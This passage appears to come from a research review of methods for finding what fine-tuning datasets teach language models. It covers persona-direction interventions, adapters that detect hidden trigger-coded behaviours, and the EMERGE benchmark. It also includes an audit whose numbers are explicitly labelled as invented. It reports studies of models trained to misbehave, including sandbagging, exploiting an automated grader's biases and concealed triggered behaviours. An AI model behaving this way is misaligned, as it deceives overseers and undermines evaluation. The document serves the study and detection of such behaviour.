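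The intervention that worked also failed a requirement Nadaf had set in advance. The model had been trained to give reckless financial advice, and the rate of such answers was supposed to stay within 5 percentage points of its original value. Instead, it fell from 90.2% to zero. The projection removed both the broad misbehaviour that several harmful datasets cause and the narrow behaviour this dataset was meant to teach, so it didn't separate a shared component from a specific one.

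Giving reckless financial advice may be one expression of the persona, in which case no intervention could remove the persona and keep the advice. The projection could also have removed the model's capacity to play any bad character. Nadaf's measurement can't distinguish these explanations because it scores the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale as the broad misbehaviour. Anything that makes all answers more aligned will push the narrow score to zero. It would be more informative to rate the financial answers on a separate scale, for example by whether they recommend the specific risky products in the training data.

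### Why the weight edits failed

Removing the persona subspace from the weight gradient left misalignment unchanged, and the model still learned the narrow task. These runs trained only the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, whereas the activation experiment trained all seven types of matrix, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Relative to each experiment's own baseline, though, the same subspace had a large effect in activations and none in the gradient.

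Nadaf also tried three edits to finished weights. The first tried to remove the model's own disposition to misbehave without harming its ability to portray a bad character, but it reduced that ability at least as much as the disposition. The second removed the persona component from the weight updates of three published misaligned models. That component was only about 0.3% of each update, and removing it did not clearly reduce broad misalignment more than the narrow behaviour in any of the three models.

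In the third edit, Nadaf removed the subspace from six matrices in the original model, then added the persona direction back to its activations in increasing doses. The same dose was enough to shift the preferences of both the edited and the unedited model towards misaligned answers by at least 4 nats, whereas the edited model should have needed a larger dose if the edit had removed the disposition. The edited model's response to the dose was also about 21% steeper. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of them lay within the subspace that the edit was meant to remove.

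The edit changed only three layers, and the other layers could still write along the same directions. Nadaf describes the subspace as having re-formed, but no training followed the edit, so the weights did not change back.

All three edits relied on the assumption that a direction found in activations can be transferred directly to the weights that write to the residual stream. This leaves out the earlier parts of the network, which also influence the activation along that direction. The weight change that controls this activation most directly is its gradient with respect to all the weights, which Nadaf did not compute. The failures are therefore evidence only against this kind of edit.

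Blocking a different set of weight directions during training, the ones that the three published models' updates had in common, reduced the preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for random directions. But it also removed most of the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, which is the same problem that the successful intervention in activations has.

### Fine-tunes with known answers

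Nobody knows in advance what a dataset of bad financial advice changes inside a model, so these experiments have no known right answer. Researchers can instead plant something themselves and check whether a method finds it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this thousands of times in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*.

The experiment covered 4,760 topics, such as the NBA or quantum mechanics. GPT-4o mini answered the same 270 questions for each topic, playing a fan who works the topic into every reply. A separate rank-1 LoRA for each topic then learned to answer this way, but only when the prompt began with a code containing three particular digits. With a wrong code or none, training kept the model close to its original behaviour. The hidden topic therefore served as the label for each weight update.

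Goel and colleagues' method, *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, trains one more LoRA on 4,660 of these updates. When researchers add this adapter to a fine-tuned model and ask what topic the model was trained on, the model's answer should be that topic. They tested the method on the remaining 100 topics, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

The adapter's average scores for five Qwen and Gemma models were between 4.1 and 4.8. For comparison, a second model read the fine-tuned model's answers to 20 questions and guessed the topic. It scored only 1.4 to 2.1 when the questions left out the code, but about as well as the adapter when they included it. The adapter therefore recovers information that questions without the code rarely reveal.

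The next table shows how far this ability transfers. Goel and colleagues built a second task, in which they trained each fine-tune on 100 news stories based on one headline and the adapter had to reconstruct that headline.

| Fine-tune and adapter | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic, rank-1 LoRA | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Hidden topic, LoRA of rank 2 to 64 | 4.54 to 4.79 | 4.80 to 4.88 |
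| Hidden topic, full fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.58 |
| News headline, adapter trained on headlines | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| News headline, adapter trained on topics | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Hidden topic, adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 1.16 |

An adapter trained only on rank-1 updates can read updates of much higher rank and, in Gemma, full fine-tuning too. The weaker Qwen result may be partly due to weaker training, since those models also mentioned their topic less readily when given the code. The adapter still worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger (4.66 for Qwen3-4B). But an adapter trained on one task was almost useless on the other.

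Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the three digits that act as the trigger, but these got none of 100 right in any of the five models, which is no better than guessing. They suggest that finding the input that sets off a behaviour is harder than finding the behaviour, just as working out which password unlocks one of a program's outputs is harder than reading the possible outputs.

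These fine-tunes are useful for studying what one dataset teaches because they share their questions, recipe and base model. The datasets differ almost entirely in topic and code, so a correct answer identifies something specific to one dataset. It doesn't show which part of the weight update holds the topic, but the same fine-tunes could test methods for finding that part. If projection splits an update into shared and unique parts, applying the unique part alone should make the model mention its topic, while applying the shared part alone should not.

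In a follow-up with larger models and more varied behaviours, *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter trained on hundreds of fine-tunes of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested on models made in quite different ways. On a benchmark of 56 models with concealed behaviours, an auditing agent with ten guesses per model succeeded 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

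Two of their other results show what a planted test should include. In tests for *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability), the adapter reported it in 33.0% of answers from two models that did it, but also in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't. The first figure would look more impressive than it is without the second. They also tested a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader in 52 ways. The adapter revealed 16 of these behaviours but never the aim behind them, which was to score well with the grader.

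Planted behaviours are also easier targets than side effects. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, point out that in tests with planted behaviours, the behaviour to report is always the one the researchers trained in. They instead collected 213 public fine-tunes, measured how each had changed in 13 categories of harmful request, and trained adapters to describe these changes. The adapters worked to some extent on new models and new categories. But each label is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's, with no control run, so an adapter could describe a change correctly even if almost any fine-tuning would have caused it.

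### Splitting the behaviour as well

Most of the tests above need a measure of behaviour, and a single misalignment rate can hide the difference between two datasets. The eight-model, 13-dataset study by Domingues and colleagues introduced a benchmark called EMERGE to address this. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, and leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour b, it compares the fine-tuned model's rate r′ with the rate r before fine-tuning:

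$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

The shift is the increase in misbehaviour after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model was deceptive in 60% of cases before fine-tuning, a shift of 0.31 means a rise of about 12 percentage points.

Domingues and colleagues compared these profiles with the usual measure, the rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions. Across 104 fine-tunes, this rate tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it was much worse at showing which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, the median gap on the behaviour where the two differed most was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when one fine-tune was tested on different samples of the items. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

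Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuning on wrong mathematics answers both gave a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but the insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the mathematics answers raised deception by 0.31. A researcher who relied only on the rate from the eight questions would miss both effects.

The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. Each fine-tune used one seed, and the 0.07 covers only variation from the choice of test items, so some of the 0.28 could be training noise. The pairs also mix different base models, which may account for part of the difference between profiles. Wrong answers can also come from lost ability, and the model with the largest overall shift, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral, lost 6.7 points on ordinary ability tests.

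A useful test of a component measures the gap between treatment and control on each behaviour, before and after the intervention. Removing a direction might eliminate dangerous advice but leave deception unchanged, and an overall rate would obscure that difference. Refusals also need to be reported separately, because EMERGE counts refusing a dangerous request as good behaviour, so an intervention that made the model refuse everything would seem to have removed its harmfulness.

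### An imagined audit

Suppose a researcher trains four models on dataset D, which contains harmful medical answers, and four on correct answers of the same length to the same questions. At a middle layer, the researcher averages each model's activations over ordinary text and subtracts the control average from the treatment average. The result is a direction v, and the claim is that "v is what dataset D taught". **All the numbers in this audit are invented.**

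The treatment models give misaligned answers to 24% of open-ended questions, and the controls to 1%, a gap of 23 points.

| Test | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Directions from the four pairs have an average cosine of 0.82, compared with 0.06 for differences between control runs | Pass |
| Random components | Removing v lowers misalignment to 9%, while removing any of 19 matched random directions leaves it at 21 to 25% | Pass |
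| Keep only v | Misalignment in the control model rises from 1% to 14% | Partial: 13 of 23 points |
| Remove v | Misalignment in the treatment model falls from 24% to 9% | Partial: 15 of 23 points |
| Unseen prompts | On 200 new questions, the gap along v has a correlation of 0.45 with the gap in misaligned answers | Pass |
| Second set of correct medical answers | The gap along v is 3.3, compared with 3.5 for the first set | Pass |
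| Harmful financial advice as the control | The gap along v is 0.3, with a 95% interval of −0.4 to 1.0 | Fail |
| Planted differences | The procedure recovers 8 of 10 planted topics but only 3 of 10 planted attitudes | Pass for topics only |

The researcher then measures each part of the behaviour separately. Removing v lowers dangerous recommendations on non-medical subjects from 31% to 9%, but deception only from 35% to 33%. Refusals don't change. On new medical questions, the treatment models give harmful answers 70% of the time and the controls 5%. Removing v lowers the treatment models' rate only to 66%.

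The original claim fails in two ways. Training on harmful financial advice moves the model about as far along v as training on D does, so v isn't unique to D. And without v, the model still gives nearly all of the bad medical advice, which is the most obvious thing D taught. The researcher also shouldn't call v a "recklessness direction" just because a tool translates it into words like "reckless", since the planted test showed that the procedure usually misses attitudes.

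The researcher can still claim that, compared with training on correct answers to the same questions, training this base model on D with this recipe moves its activations along v, and that this movement causes much of the rise in dangerous recommendations on other subjects. To find what D teaches that harmful financial advice doesn't, the researcher would have to use the financial runs as the control from the start and measure the answers to medical questions.
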